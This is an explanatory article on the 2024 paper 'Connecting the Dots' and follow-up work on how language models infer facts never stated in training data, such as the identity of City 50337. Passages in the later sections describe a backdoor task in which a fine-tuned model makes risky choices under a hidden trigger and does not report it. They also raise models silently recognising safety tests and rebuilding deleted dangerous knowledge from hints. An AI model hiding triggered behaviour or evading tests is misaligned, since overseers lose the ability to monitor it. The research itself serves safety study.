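# "Connecting the Dots" (June 2024): how language models infer and state facts that no training document contains

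## The question the paper asked and how its tests work

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of text. In *Connecting the Dots* (June 2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether such a model can also learn facts that its training text implies but never states. In their main example, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short documents about a place labelled "City 50337". Each document gave one distance or direction, such as that Santiago is 11,800 kilometres away or that the city lies north of Kinshasa. None gave the city's name. They then asked the model what City 50337 is, which country it is in and what people there eat, without including any of the documents in the prompt (the text that a user gives a model to respond to). The city was Paris, and the model often answered correctly.

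Johannes Treutlein and Dami Choi were joint first authors of "Connecting the Dots", and their co-authors were Jan Betley, Cem Anil, Samuel Marks, Roger Grosse and Owain Evans. Treutlein, Choi and Betley did the work with Evans during an Astra Fellowship, a programme at the AI safety research centre Constellation. Evans had the initial idea for the experiments and managed the project. The preprint came out on 20 June 2024, and Treutlein posted a shorter version the next day on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers who work on making AI systems do what people intend. The team presented the paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that December.

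The motive for the paper was to find out whether a model can rebuild a fact deleted from its training data using hints that remain. A developer who does not want a model to know how to make a pathogen can delete every document that explains it, but hints will remain, scattered across documents that look harmless individually. Evans (2023) raised the same possibility for weapons in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk from six months before the paper. If the instructions are deleted but the science and engineering are left in, a model with a huge training set may be able to work out the deleted instructions. The city experiment is a harmless version of this, in which the city's name is the deleted fact and the distances are the hints.

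### Evidence in the prompt and evidence in training

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next word of each training document. Developers first train the model on a vast general collection of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen dataset. When it ends, the model no longer has access to the documents, and whatever it learned from them is stored in its weights.

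A model can also learn from its prompt, with no change to its weights. If the prompt contains ten worked examples of a task, the model will usually continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. Models tend to do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer (a chain of thought), because each step becomes part of the text they are working from.

Evans used a simple logic example to show what changes when the evidence is no longer in the prompt. GPT-4 can easily tell whether B is true when the prompt contains "A implies B" and "A". But if a model is trained on those two statements as separate documents and the prompt contains only the question, it has to recall both premises from its weights and combine them internally, without written steps.

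This is called out-of-context reasoning (OOCR). In the March 2026 primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the context window, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The primer's example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If a model replies "Camilo José Cela" straight away, it has presumably combined two facts internally, whereas a model that first writes down "1989" is reasoning in context.

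For the Nobel question, Evans assumes that the model joins the premises in the forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next piece of text. When the conclusion rests on a large body of data, the model could instead have done some of the reasoning during training, as it found a compact way to predict that data. The 2023 talk includes an argument for taking this possibility seriously. A model is very unlikely to recall a hundred separate premises one after another as it answers, but it might have merged them during training, in which case it only needs to recall the result.

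*Connecting the Dots* studies the case with many documents, which Treutlein and colleagues call inductive OOCR. The model infers a hidden fact from a large set of training documents, none of which states it, and uses the fact later. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it, and this doubt applies to the Nobel example. The set-up here removes the doubt, because the model could not have memorised that City 50337 is Paris when nobody had ever written it.

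### What earlier experiments had found

The word "out-of-context" comes from a group at Cambridge, who used it in a 2023 workshop paper, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*. In a fuller version that October, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings. Some training documents were questions and answers about, say, "xyz". Others, always separate, linked "xyz" to Cleopatra. The fine-tuned model answered new questions about a string better if a correct link had been somewhere in its training data, although the link was never in the same document as a question. (Their main interest was in trust: the model absorbed more from links that carried a tag which had been reliable before.)

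In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues borrowed the term and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. Under their definition, a training document must influence the model's output even though its connection to the prompt is far from obvious. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. They then asked the model a question in English and prompted it to respond as Pangolin.

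This failed at first, when the training data had a single description of each chatbot, copied 300 times. Accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% when they replaced the copies with 300 different rewordings. Combining two documents was harder. When the prompt mentioned only the fictitious company behind Pangolin, the model had to connect the company to the chatbot and the chatbot to German, and the best model's accuracy was 9%. Berglund and colleagues suggested that future work try many more documents than two.

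Much the same team then found a starker failure in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They trained models on sentences like "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". The models gave the right name no more probability than a random one, and here rewording did not help. A model like GPT-4 can easily make the reversal when the original sentence is in the prompt.

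Results through the end of 2023 were mixed at best, even though the training documents in all of these studies stated the relevant facts outright. One might have guessed that a fact no document states would be even harder for a model to learn.

### The formal set-up

Treutlein and colleagues define the problem in terms of a hidden fact z, which they call the latent. One procedure, φ_T(z), generates training documents from z, and another, φ_E(z), generates test questions. They sample documents d₁, …, dₙ from φ_T(z), fine-tune the model on them, and then ask it questions sampled from φ_E(z). Success counts as inductive OOCR only if the questions differ in form from the training documents and a model could not answer them well without having learned z from those documents.

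In the city task, z is the identity of City 50337, which is Paris. To make a distance document, φ_T picks a known city, computes its distance from Paris, adds a random error of up to 200 kilometres either way, converts to miles half the time and rounds to the nearest hundred. One document is compatible with a ring of places around the known city. Several hundred documents narrow the location to a small region, but only if the learner combines them. The known cities are all at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, so no document gives away the answer by naming a nearby city.

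Each training run had five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each hidden city was paired with 500 known cities and the other four hidden ones, with one question about distance and one about direction for every pair. Adding one question about the city's distance from itself makes 1,009 questions per city. Each question was worded in five ways, giving 5,045 documents per city and 25,225 in all.

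Test questions need to differ in form because a model could get good at predicting distances without being able to do anything else with what it had learned. Asking for the distance to a new known city only repeats the training task, whereas asking for a typical food requires the model to connect the label with what it already knows about France. The most direct test, which the paper calls a reflection question, asks for z. Four more tasks follow the same plan.

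| Task | Latent z | One training document | One test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which city a label stands for | The distance from one known city | What is a common food there? |
| Coins | How biased a named coin is | The result of one flip | Would you bet 25 or 75 on heads? |
| Functions | The arithmetic rule behind a name | The output for one input | What is the rule, written in Python? |
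| Mixture of Functions | Which two rules the data come from | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two, with no name | Which rules could have produced the output? |
| Parity Learning | Which of eight named variables are 1 and which are 0 | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even | What is the value of this variable? |

### Names, wordings and guesses

A model's knowledge and habits from pretraining could produce a right answer without the inference being tested. For example, a function's name could reveal what it does, as "add_five" would. The Functions task therefore used a random string of six lowercase letters, such as "rkadzu", for each name, with a new set for every training run. Treutlein and colleagues kept only strings that the model splits into exactly three tokens (chunks of text), so that differences in splitting would not affect the results. The coins had the same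 neutral names, such as "KLS", in every run, but the bias assigned to a given name varied between runs.

Even random strings are not perfectly neutral. When asked for the rule behind some names, possibly those beginning with "py", the model replied in the format Python uses to display a function in memory. In the city task, an instruction at the top of every prompt explained that a GPS company gives cities ID codes, so the model only had to infer which real city "City 50337" stood for.

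In the Pangolin experiments, Berglund and colleagues had found that rewordings worked where copies failed. "Connecting the Dots" likewise varied its training documents. The city questions came in five phrasings. A coin flip could appear in 15 forms, such as a printed "H" or "success" in a bet on heads, and the function documents varied the layout of the Python code around each number.

The remaining possibility is a lucky guess. Paris is famous, so a model that knows nothing about City 50337 may well say "Paris" if pressed to name a city. To measure how often this happens, Treutlein and colleagues used a shuffled-name baseline. They kept the correct answer for one name fixed, asked the fine-tuned model about other names, and counted how often it gave that answer anyway. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original would not rule out guessing on open questions, because the original mostly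 refuses to answer questions about a code it has never seen.

Suppose a model replies "x + 14" whichever of the 19 functions the question is about. It is right for one function, so it scores 1/19. Its baseline is also 1/19, because under the shuffled names it still gives the target answer whenever the target is x + 14 and never for the other 18. The model has therefore shown no knowledge of the functions. A model that knew every function would score 1 against a baseline of 0. A score above the baseline shows that the model has attached some information to the particular name, but not necessarily the whole of z. A model that had learned only that "rkadzu" adds something would also beat the baseline on many multiple-choice questions.

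The original model does answer multiple-choice questions about cities, so it served as the baseline for those. The researchers made the questions hard by using nearby countries as the wrong options. But models favoured whichever country lay in the middle of the others, as France would if it were listed with its nearest neighbours. For a question about France, the researchers therefore used the countries around Belgium as the options: France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and the United Kingdom. They asked each question with the options in all 120 possible orders.

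Training included no examples of the types of question used in the tests, with one exception. In the Functions task, two tests require the model to combine functions, either by feeding the output of one into another (composition) or by adding or subtracting their outputs. The training data contained examples of such combinations, but only for eight of the 19 functions. The tests used the other 11, which the model had seen only as single inputs and outputs. Treutlein and colleagues report that the task was too hard for the model without training examples of combinations.

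## What the models inferred in the five tasks

In all five tasks, the fine-tuned models answered questions about the hidden facts better than chance, but the margin varied widely. Treutlein and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-3.5 and repeated four of the five tasks on GPT-4, both now several generations old. Most scores are the probability that a model gave to the right answer, averaged over several training runs with different names and data.

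### Locations

The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on distances and directions, each with different codes for the five hidden cities. They first checked how well the models had learned the training task. For distant cities that were not in the training data, the predicted distance was off by 283 kilometres on average. The models did worse on cities less than 2,000 kilometres away, probably because they had trouble giving distances shorter than those they had trained on.

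When asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time, not counting refusals. They could also pick out Paris when the other options were Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. To answer the food question, a model had to work out the country from the code and then choose a dish from that country. The models gave the right dish 57% probability when the four wrong options came from nearby countries, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers only used dishes that GPT-3.5 could already match to a country, so wrong answers are unlikely to come from not knowing the dish.

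All five hidden cities are famous. Treutlein and colleagues chose large cities to get around GPT-3.5's bias towards well-known ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby cities in Turkey. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France. The distances seem to have narrowed the answer to a region, and the model then favoured the best-known city there. The models would probably have scored lower than 56% on a random selection of cities.

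### Functions

The 19 functions were simple rules for whole numbers, such as x − 1, 3x or the remainder after dividing by 2. About half of the 96,000 training documents gave one function's output for one input between −99 and 98, so each input-output pair appeared about 13 times in training. The rest were the examples of combined functions.

In the most direct test, the model had to write the function as a line of Python, which the researchers checked by running it on a range of inputs. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with those that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. It was also erratic, defining x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and x + 5 almost never. For x + 5 it often gave x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but couldn't state which one. The researchers don't know why the results for these two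 functions differed so much. They suggest that the other functions in the same training run may have interfered, or that the difference is noise and another set of runs would give different results.

Functions like x − 1 are so common in ordinary code that the model might only recognise rules it has seen many times. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with functions that add or subtract numbers of up to 1,000. GPT-3.5 could still write definitions for rules as arbitrary as x + 883. (This function also appeared in the examples of combined functions, but no training document gave its definition.)

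The models could also often invert the functions, giving an input that would produce a stated output, even though their training had only shown inputs followed by outputs. This seems surprising given the Reversal Curse, where models that had learned a fact in one direction, such as the link between an invented film and its director, could not use it in the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge explains the difference. Once a model has worked out that a function subtracts 1, it can undo the function using what it learned about subtraction in pretraining, but it learned nothing there that connects the invented film to its director.

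Combining functions was much harder. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by 6% when it had to feed one function's output into another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two outputs. The researchers had made this test easier by limiting inputs to between −15 and 14.

### Two functions without names

In the tasks so far, every document has a label, such as "City 50337", for the thing the model has to learn about. The Mixture of Functions task has no such label. For each training run, the researchers picked two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder after dividing x by 2. They then generated 6,000 documents, each showing three inputs and their outputs for one of the two functions, chosen at random.

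When the model has to predict the first output in a document, it has no evidence of which function is in use, so the best it can do is give each of the two possible outputs half the probability. GPT-3.5 learned to do this almost perfectly. It was much worse at identifying the functions. In that test, the model had to pick from a list of all five the functions that could have produced the outputs, and an answer counted only if it contained exactly the right two. The models did poorly in absolute terms but beat the baseline. They also beat it when asked how many functions there were.

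These results depended on the prompt. The models did better when the researchers put a training-style example, with its outputs blanked out, before the question. But in a test that asked for the largest or smallest possible output, using more than one such example tended to make the answers worse.

### Coins

Each document in the Coins task gives the result of one flip, so a single document reveals very little. Each training run had four coins: two fair ones, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half of the runs and 80% in the other half. There were 1,500 documents about each coin.

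To see how many flips it takes to tell these biases apart, suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, and that both are equally likely at the outset. A head is 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 times as likely if the coin's bias is 0.8. A tail is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times as likely if the bias is 0.7. After n flips with H heads, the evidence therefore favours 0.8 if

H × ln(0.8/0.7) > (n − H) × ln(0.3/0.2),

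which works out as H > 0.752n. For 122 flips, this puts the threshold at about 92 heads. A 0.7 coin gives about 85 heads on average and a 0.8 coin about 98, but either can end up on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. A 0.7 coin gives 92 heads or more about 11% of the time, and a 0.8 coin gives fewer than 92 about 9% of the time. The average error is just under 10%, and Treutlein and colleagues calculate that 122 is the smallest number of flips that achieves this. An error below 5% takes 200 flips.

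GPT-3.5 could usually tell which side a biased coin favoured and bet accordingly, but it couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did very well at both. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, even those trained on 0.7 coins, so the preferred answer was right for only half of the models. But the preference was stronger in models trained on 0.8 coins. From its strength alone, the researchers could tell which coins a model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. By the calculation above, accuracy this high requires evidence from more than a hundred documents.

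The preference for 0.8 may be connected to the fine-tuned models' unexpected tendency to exaggerate a coin's bias when predicting flips. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the best prediction gives heads a probability of 0.8, but the models gave it about 0.97. For a 0.7 coin, they gave it about 0.82. One possible cause is OpenAI's earlier training of these models on human feedback, which is known to make a model's probabilities more extreme. Another is some undisclosed step in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. When the models had to write the bias out as code, GPT-4's answers matched the exaggerated values better than the true ones, but GPT-3.5's did not.

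### Parity Learning

Working out the eight variables from odd and even sums is a well-known hard problem for machine learning, because a learner that knows every variable in a sum except one still can't determine whether the sum is odd or even. Roughly 6% of the documents are easier. A variable can appear more than once in a sum, and two copies cancel out, which in these documents leaves only a single variable.

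After training on 32,000 documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable 80% probability on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in small programs, for example to work out which of two words a program would print. Some of these tests needed worked examples with other variables in the prompt, because the models had trained only on the answers 0 and 1 and had become worse at giving any other kind of answer.

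"Connecting the Dots" repeated this task on Llama 3, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which takes less computing power than full fine-tuning because it trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training used 384,000 documents, twelve times as many as for GPT-3.5. Both sizes of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, beat the baseline. The smaller model did better on reflection questions, and the larger one did better on some of the questions that required using a variable's value.

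### The same evidence in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 could infer the hidden facts through in-context learning. They put up to 200 training documents in the prompt, all relevant to the question, and did not allow a chain of thought. The model essentially failed in Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. In the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but scored lower on average than it did after fine-tuning.

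The comparison was unequal, since the fine-tuned models had trained on up to 32,000 relevant documents. But increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference to the scores, which suggests that the number of documents was not the main problem. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden facts during training. If GPT-3.5 can't infer a fact from 200 documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling memorised documents as it answers.

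"Connecting the Dots" warns against concluding that fine-tuning is better than in-context learning in general. The researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and did not try to get the best out of in-context learning. When given the city documents in its prompt, GPT-4o did better than the weaker GPT-3.5, but still not as well as a fine-tuned model.

In later experiments, by contrast, models have often generalized better from facts in the prompt than from fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. Asked reversed questions about the invented celebrities from the Reversal Curse experiments, the model got almost all of them wrong after fine-tuning but almost all of them right with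 the whole dataset in its prompt. Prompting also worked much better than fine-tuning for simple deductions about made-up things, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar gap with invented news items. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and the models had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4. Versions of Qwen 2.5 with at least 3 billion weights usually answered such questions well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

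This may be partly because GPT-3.5 was not very good at learning from its prompt. The smallest models that Park and colleagues tested did badly even when the news was in their prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found that a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash made some deductions better after fine-tuning than from the prompt.

The later datasets also differed in what the model had to learn. City 50337 was a new name for Paris, which GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about, and thousands of documents gave clues to which city it was. Once the model had linked the name to Paris, it could use its existing knowledge of the city. The later datasets stated their facts outright, but the model had to learn new relations and then draw conclusions from them. Lampinen and colleagues considered this difference when they tested how models learn procedures. They invented a strange variant of calculus because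 the 2024 results had shown that a model can learn a familiar procedure under a new name just by linking the two. With only a few examples of the invented procedure, in-context learning worked better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew.

A follow-up study suggests that some failures after fine-tuning come from trouble using stored facts rather than a failure to store them. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then rewarded it for reaching correct answers through a long chain of thought. The model then made deductions from two facts almost as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. The reward training also helped with a second set of facts that it hadn't covered. Reversals remained difficult. To find the celebrity who fitted a description,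 the model listed names one by one and checked what it remembered about each, which only works if the right name comes up and the check is accurate. This is not out-of-context reasoning, because the model writes the facts out before using them.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent advantage for either method of learning. The researchers taught invented grammars to 18 open models, using the same example strings for both methods, and tested whether the models gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with one small error. Fine-tuning was better for the grammar that the model had learned, but the two methods did equally well when the researchers changed some of its rules. In-context learning varied much more from model to model and was worst when the strings consisted of tokens that are rare in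 pretraining. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. The random names in the 2024 experiments, such as "rkadzu", may therefore have hurt in-context learning.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

GPT-4 had a higher average score than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models. They didn't compare the two on Functions because of the cost. In Locations, GPT-4 had learned the training task better, with an average error of about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. But in Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, the two models were about equally good at the training task, so GPT-4 must have scored higher because it used the hidden facts better. That may partly reflect better reasoning in general.

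This is some evidence that larger models are better at inductive out-of-context reasoning, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in design or whether its service fine-tunes them in the same way, so something other than size may explain the difference. GPT-4 was also no better than GPT-3.5 at stating a coin's exact bias. The two Llama 3 models allow a cleaner comparison because they belong to one family and the researchers controlled the fine-tuning. The smaller of the two was better at stating the hidden values.

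## How a model comes to state what it was never told

The Functions documents trained GPT-3.5 only to predict outputs. A memorised table of 3,762 entries, covering 19 functions with 198 inputs each, would have been enough to predict the output of any single function. A model that had learned only this table could not explain what "rkadzu" does. But GPT-3.5 could write many of the rules in Python, so fine-tuning must have changed something that its existing ability to write code could use.

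### What a name might encode

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues guessed in their Forum post that the model might learn an embedding for each name that encodes the latent. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. If training moved the embeddings for "rkadzu" towards whatever the model uses to represent "add 14", the model could answer questions about "rkadzu" as if they were about adding 14.

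Two results didn't fit the simplest version of this idea. The models could use a name however the text was split into tokens, even though a space in front of the name can change its tokens and therefore its embeddings. They could also select the variable that had a given value, which takes more than looking up what a name stands for. Treutlein and colleagues still thought it likely that models form some internal representation of each name that encodes its value. This representation would have to arise later in the network than the embeddings.

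They also worried that this mechanism might only work in experiments with convenient labels, since a hidden fact in real training data may have no name. They created the Mixture of Functions task to address this. Because the model beat the baseline on that task, the researchers concluded that inductive out-of-context reasoning can work without a representation of a particular name. They suspected the model had instead tied what it learned to the format of the prompts.

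### An old concept with a new trigger

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, gave a more detailed account in a comment under the post. He started from the fact that a large model can already answer questions about a function such as x − 176 if a user types it into the prompt. So some pattern in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text) must represent this function. The model need not have seen x − 176 in pretraining, just as it can discuss Gandalf as a Martian pirate without having read about one.

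A network processes text in a series of layers, each working on the activations from the layer before. Byrnes described what happens after fine-tuning in three steps:

1. The earliest layers read an input of the form f(…).
2. Layers a little further on reach a state that amounts to the idea of "x − 176".
3. The remaining layers work out what follows from this idea and produce a fitting output.

On this account, everything except the link from step 1 to step 2 exists before fine-tuning. At first, "f" activates the concept of x − 176 only to a tiny, random extent, as it does every other concept. Each weight update then strengthens the link slightly, because activating that concept improves the model's predictions. By the end, "f" activates the concept strongly, and the model can do anything with "f" that it could already do with x − 176.

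This includes writing the definition. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, was struck that the model could put the function into words although nothing in the training data required it, and called this ability a coincidence. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that pretraining would have taught it, because a model that has the idea of x − 176 in its activations needs to be able to write "x − 176" to predict ordinary code and maths homework.

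Byrnes suggested that the trigger need not be a name. In the Mixture of Functions task, it could be any message consisting of a number, or even any input at all.

Byrnes therefore found the results unsurprising and doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for them, unless a model reasons every time it produces a token. The disagreement is partly about where to look for the reasoning. In the city task, nearly all of it would happen during training on Byrnes's account, as each distance strengthens or weakens the link between "City 50337" and various places until the link to Paris is the strongest. Evans also thinks some of the reasoning may happen during training.

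### Predicting well and defining badly

Evans replied in the comments that this explanation made sense, but pointed out that the models predicted the training data much more reliably than they stated the latent or answered other questions about it. If fine-tuning only attached a name to a concept, one would expect a model that predicts a function's outputs well to define the function well too.

In the thread under Treutlein and colleagues' post, another commenter asked whether a model that defines a function wrongly also makes predictions that are wrong in the same way. One of the researchers checked this by comparing, for each model and function, how well the model defined the function with how well it predicted outputs for inputs outside the training range. The correlation was only about 0.16, so differences in one score account for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

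The researcher then examined one model that had learned the function 1.75x. Its predictions were good within the training range but went wrong below it. Many of its definitions had the right form but the wrong number, multiplying x by 1.5, 2, 2.8 or 3.5, and one multiplied it by 15.72. Its predictions were much closer to the true function than to its own definitions.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of Byrnes's account, in which a single active concept produces both the predictions and the definition. The model may have learned something more precise about the outputs than it could state. But the check was informal, and the close look covered only one function. The correlation could also be low because most models predicted nearly everything correctly, leaving little variation to compare.

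### Looking for the link inside a model

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-3.5's activations, so Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the Locations and Functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that anyone can download (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025). They also used two tasks from later experiments on whether models trained to make risky choices can report that they do so.

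Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, putting the small add-on either in every layer or in just one. One layer was enough for all three tasks, and the best layer was the 2nd for the function 3x + 2, the 15th for Tokyo and the 22nd for risky or safe choices. LoRA on all layers also worked for the risk task, but it failed almost completely on the test questions for Functions and Locations. They suggest that using only one layer probably keeps the model from overfitting, which means fitting the training documents in a way that doesn't carry over to other questions.

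With only one altered layer, they could measure exactly what fine-tuning had added to the activations at each token. They did this for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. This gives 40 vectors (lists of numbers), which they compared in all 780 possible pairs using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Nearly all of the values were close to 1 or −1. The add-on could have changed the activations differently for different tokens, but it had learned to push them along almost the same line every time.

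A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to push it towards a concept. To test whether the add-on was essentially one, Wang and colleagues extracted its main direction, set the strength to the average they had measured, and used the result as a steering vector in place of the add-on. For 3x + 2, the model could still answer some questions about the function, though less well and less consistently than with the LoRA add-on. The add-on therefore works much like a steering vector but is not quite one. Its strength could vary, and because the comparison ignored the sign, it may also have pushed in opposite directions on different tokens.

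They next trained steering vectors from scratch on the same documents, without LoRA. For Functions and Locations, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. In the risk task, they added it at the last token before the model's answer. These vectors did at least as well as LoRA on the test questions in every task except the one with a backdoor, described below.

This strongly supports the last of Byrnes's three steps. A steering vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if adding one at a code name lets Gemma describe a function after training only on the function's outputs, the ability to describe it must have been there already. Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" that is much the same as Byrnes's explanation. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the concept, that other parts of the model use it for many tasks, and that fine-tuning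 steers the activations towards it.

Their evidence on the concept itself is less clear. One way to interpret a vector is to convert it directly into scores for possible next tokens, as the model's final step does with activations, and see which tokens score highest. For a model trained to make safe choices, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Kannada. For Tokyo, they included "teger", "URI" and "engender", which have no obvious connection to the city.

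You can also build a vector for a hidden city without training, by subtracting the model's average activations for "City 12345" from those for "London". Adding this difference whenever the code appears works well in early layers. For the functions, the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from the ones built this way, and repeated training runs on the same function also produced considerably different vectors. So there seem to be many ways to get the later layers to treat a name as a particular function, and "the idea of x − 176" may not correspond to one fixed pattern at the point where training changes the activations.

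In the backdoor task, the model learned to make risky choices when the prompt contained a certain trigger and safe ones otherwise, and was then tested on whether it would report having such a trigger. LoRA and a steering vector both taught the behaviour almost perfectly, even on new examples. Neither taught the model to report having a trigger, and both scored lower than the original model on those questions. Because LoRA failed too, we can't use this task to determine whether some kinds of out-of-context reasoning, such as reporting behaviour that depends on a condition, need more than a steering vector.

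It is still odd that a vector added to every prompt could make the model behave differently depending on the trigger. Wang and colleagues think the vector may change which earlier tokens the model draws information from, so that the model picks up the trigger if there is one. When they restored the original model's settings for selecting those tokens in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to the 2024 results. Wang and colleagues did not test Coins, Parity Learning or Mixture of Functions, and by adding vectors only at the code names, they assumed that the name carries the hidden fact. The failure of LoRA on all layers is a bigger problem, because it means the simple mechanism appeared in Gemma mainly when the researchers left the model little room to learn anything else. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its fine-tuning service changed GPT-3.5.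 If overfitting caused the failure, though, the result fits Evans's observation. A model with more freedom can learn to predict the training documents partly without using the general concept, and would then be better at predicting than at explaining.

### Why training would find the general solution

Byrnes's account explains how a link to an existing concept would produce the results, but training could also have built the table of 3,762 entries. A reader who later reviewed the post argued that the general solution is simpler and more efficient, and that small weight updates can lead to it, at least if the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations. In the Functions task, for example, every document about "rkadzu" would strengthen the same link, while each entry in a table would get support from only about 13 documents. The reviewer conceded that this is easy to say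 in hindsight and would not have predicted the result.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, make this argument more formally for a different task, and find that the same preference for simple solutions can teach a model falsehoods. If the people in the training data who live in Paris also speak French, a model that learns that Raul lives in Paris will infer that he speaks French. But if the people who live in a certain country happen to code in Java, the model will also infer that a new resident does.

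Huang and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using invented people. Each experiment had five pairs of facts, such as five cities and the language that goes with each. The training data gave both facts for a fifth of the people and only the first for the rest, and the models had to supply the second. The score was the expected answer's rank among all ten cities and languages, with 0 as the top rank.

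With true pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13, so the models were almost always right. The other four sets of pairs were arbitrary: cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music. A model that had learned only what type of answer to give, and guessed among the five options, would have an average rank of 2. The models did better in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and arbitrary set. The exceptions were Qwen 2 on two sets and Mistral on one. Two of these three involved cities with the wrong languages, where the models had to learn something that contradicted their pretraining. A model could learn the association from four people per pair with both facts.

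To explain this, Huang and colleagues studied a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind these language models. Part of its calculation multiplies two matrices, W_O and W_V, which together determine how information about a token affects the prediction. The model learned to supply the missing facts when training adjusted the two matrices separately, but not when the researchers replaced them with one combined matrix, W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ. Both versions use the same formula, so the difference must come from how training finds a solution.

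Huang and colleagues prove that adjusting the matrices separately favours solutions in which W_OV has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns that make up the matrix. Roughly speaking, using one pattern for everyone who lives in Paris and speaks French gives a smaller nuclear norm than storing the two facts separately for each person. The model then applies the whole pattern, including the language, to a new person who lives in Paris. This happens whether or not living in Paris is the reason for speaking French.

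The task differs from those in "Connecting the Dots". Huang and colleagues' models were given the answer explicitly for some people and had to extend it to others, while GPT-3.5 had no solved examples and had to use geography it had learned in pretraining to infer Paris from the distances. The one-layer model has no such knowledge, so the proof doesn't explain that part of the inference.

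## Why readers worried about knowledge acquired out of sight

If a model can learn facts that no document states, developers can't find out everything it knows by reading its training data. Treutlein and colleagues saw this as a possible obstacle to monitoring and controlling what models learn. Their Forum post and the comments under it discuss whether deleting dangerous facts from the training data is enough to keep a model from learning them, whether a model could recognize safety tests without writing down any reasoning, and whether inferred concepts could build on one another until nobody understands what a model knows.

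### Deleting a fact but leaving the hints

In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, an interview about the paper, Evans compared filtering training data to crossing out passages. The text around each gap remains, and a model could use it as hints.

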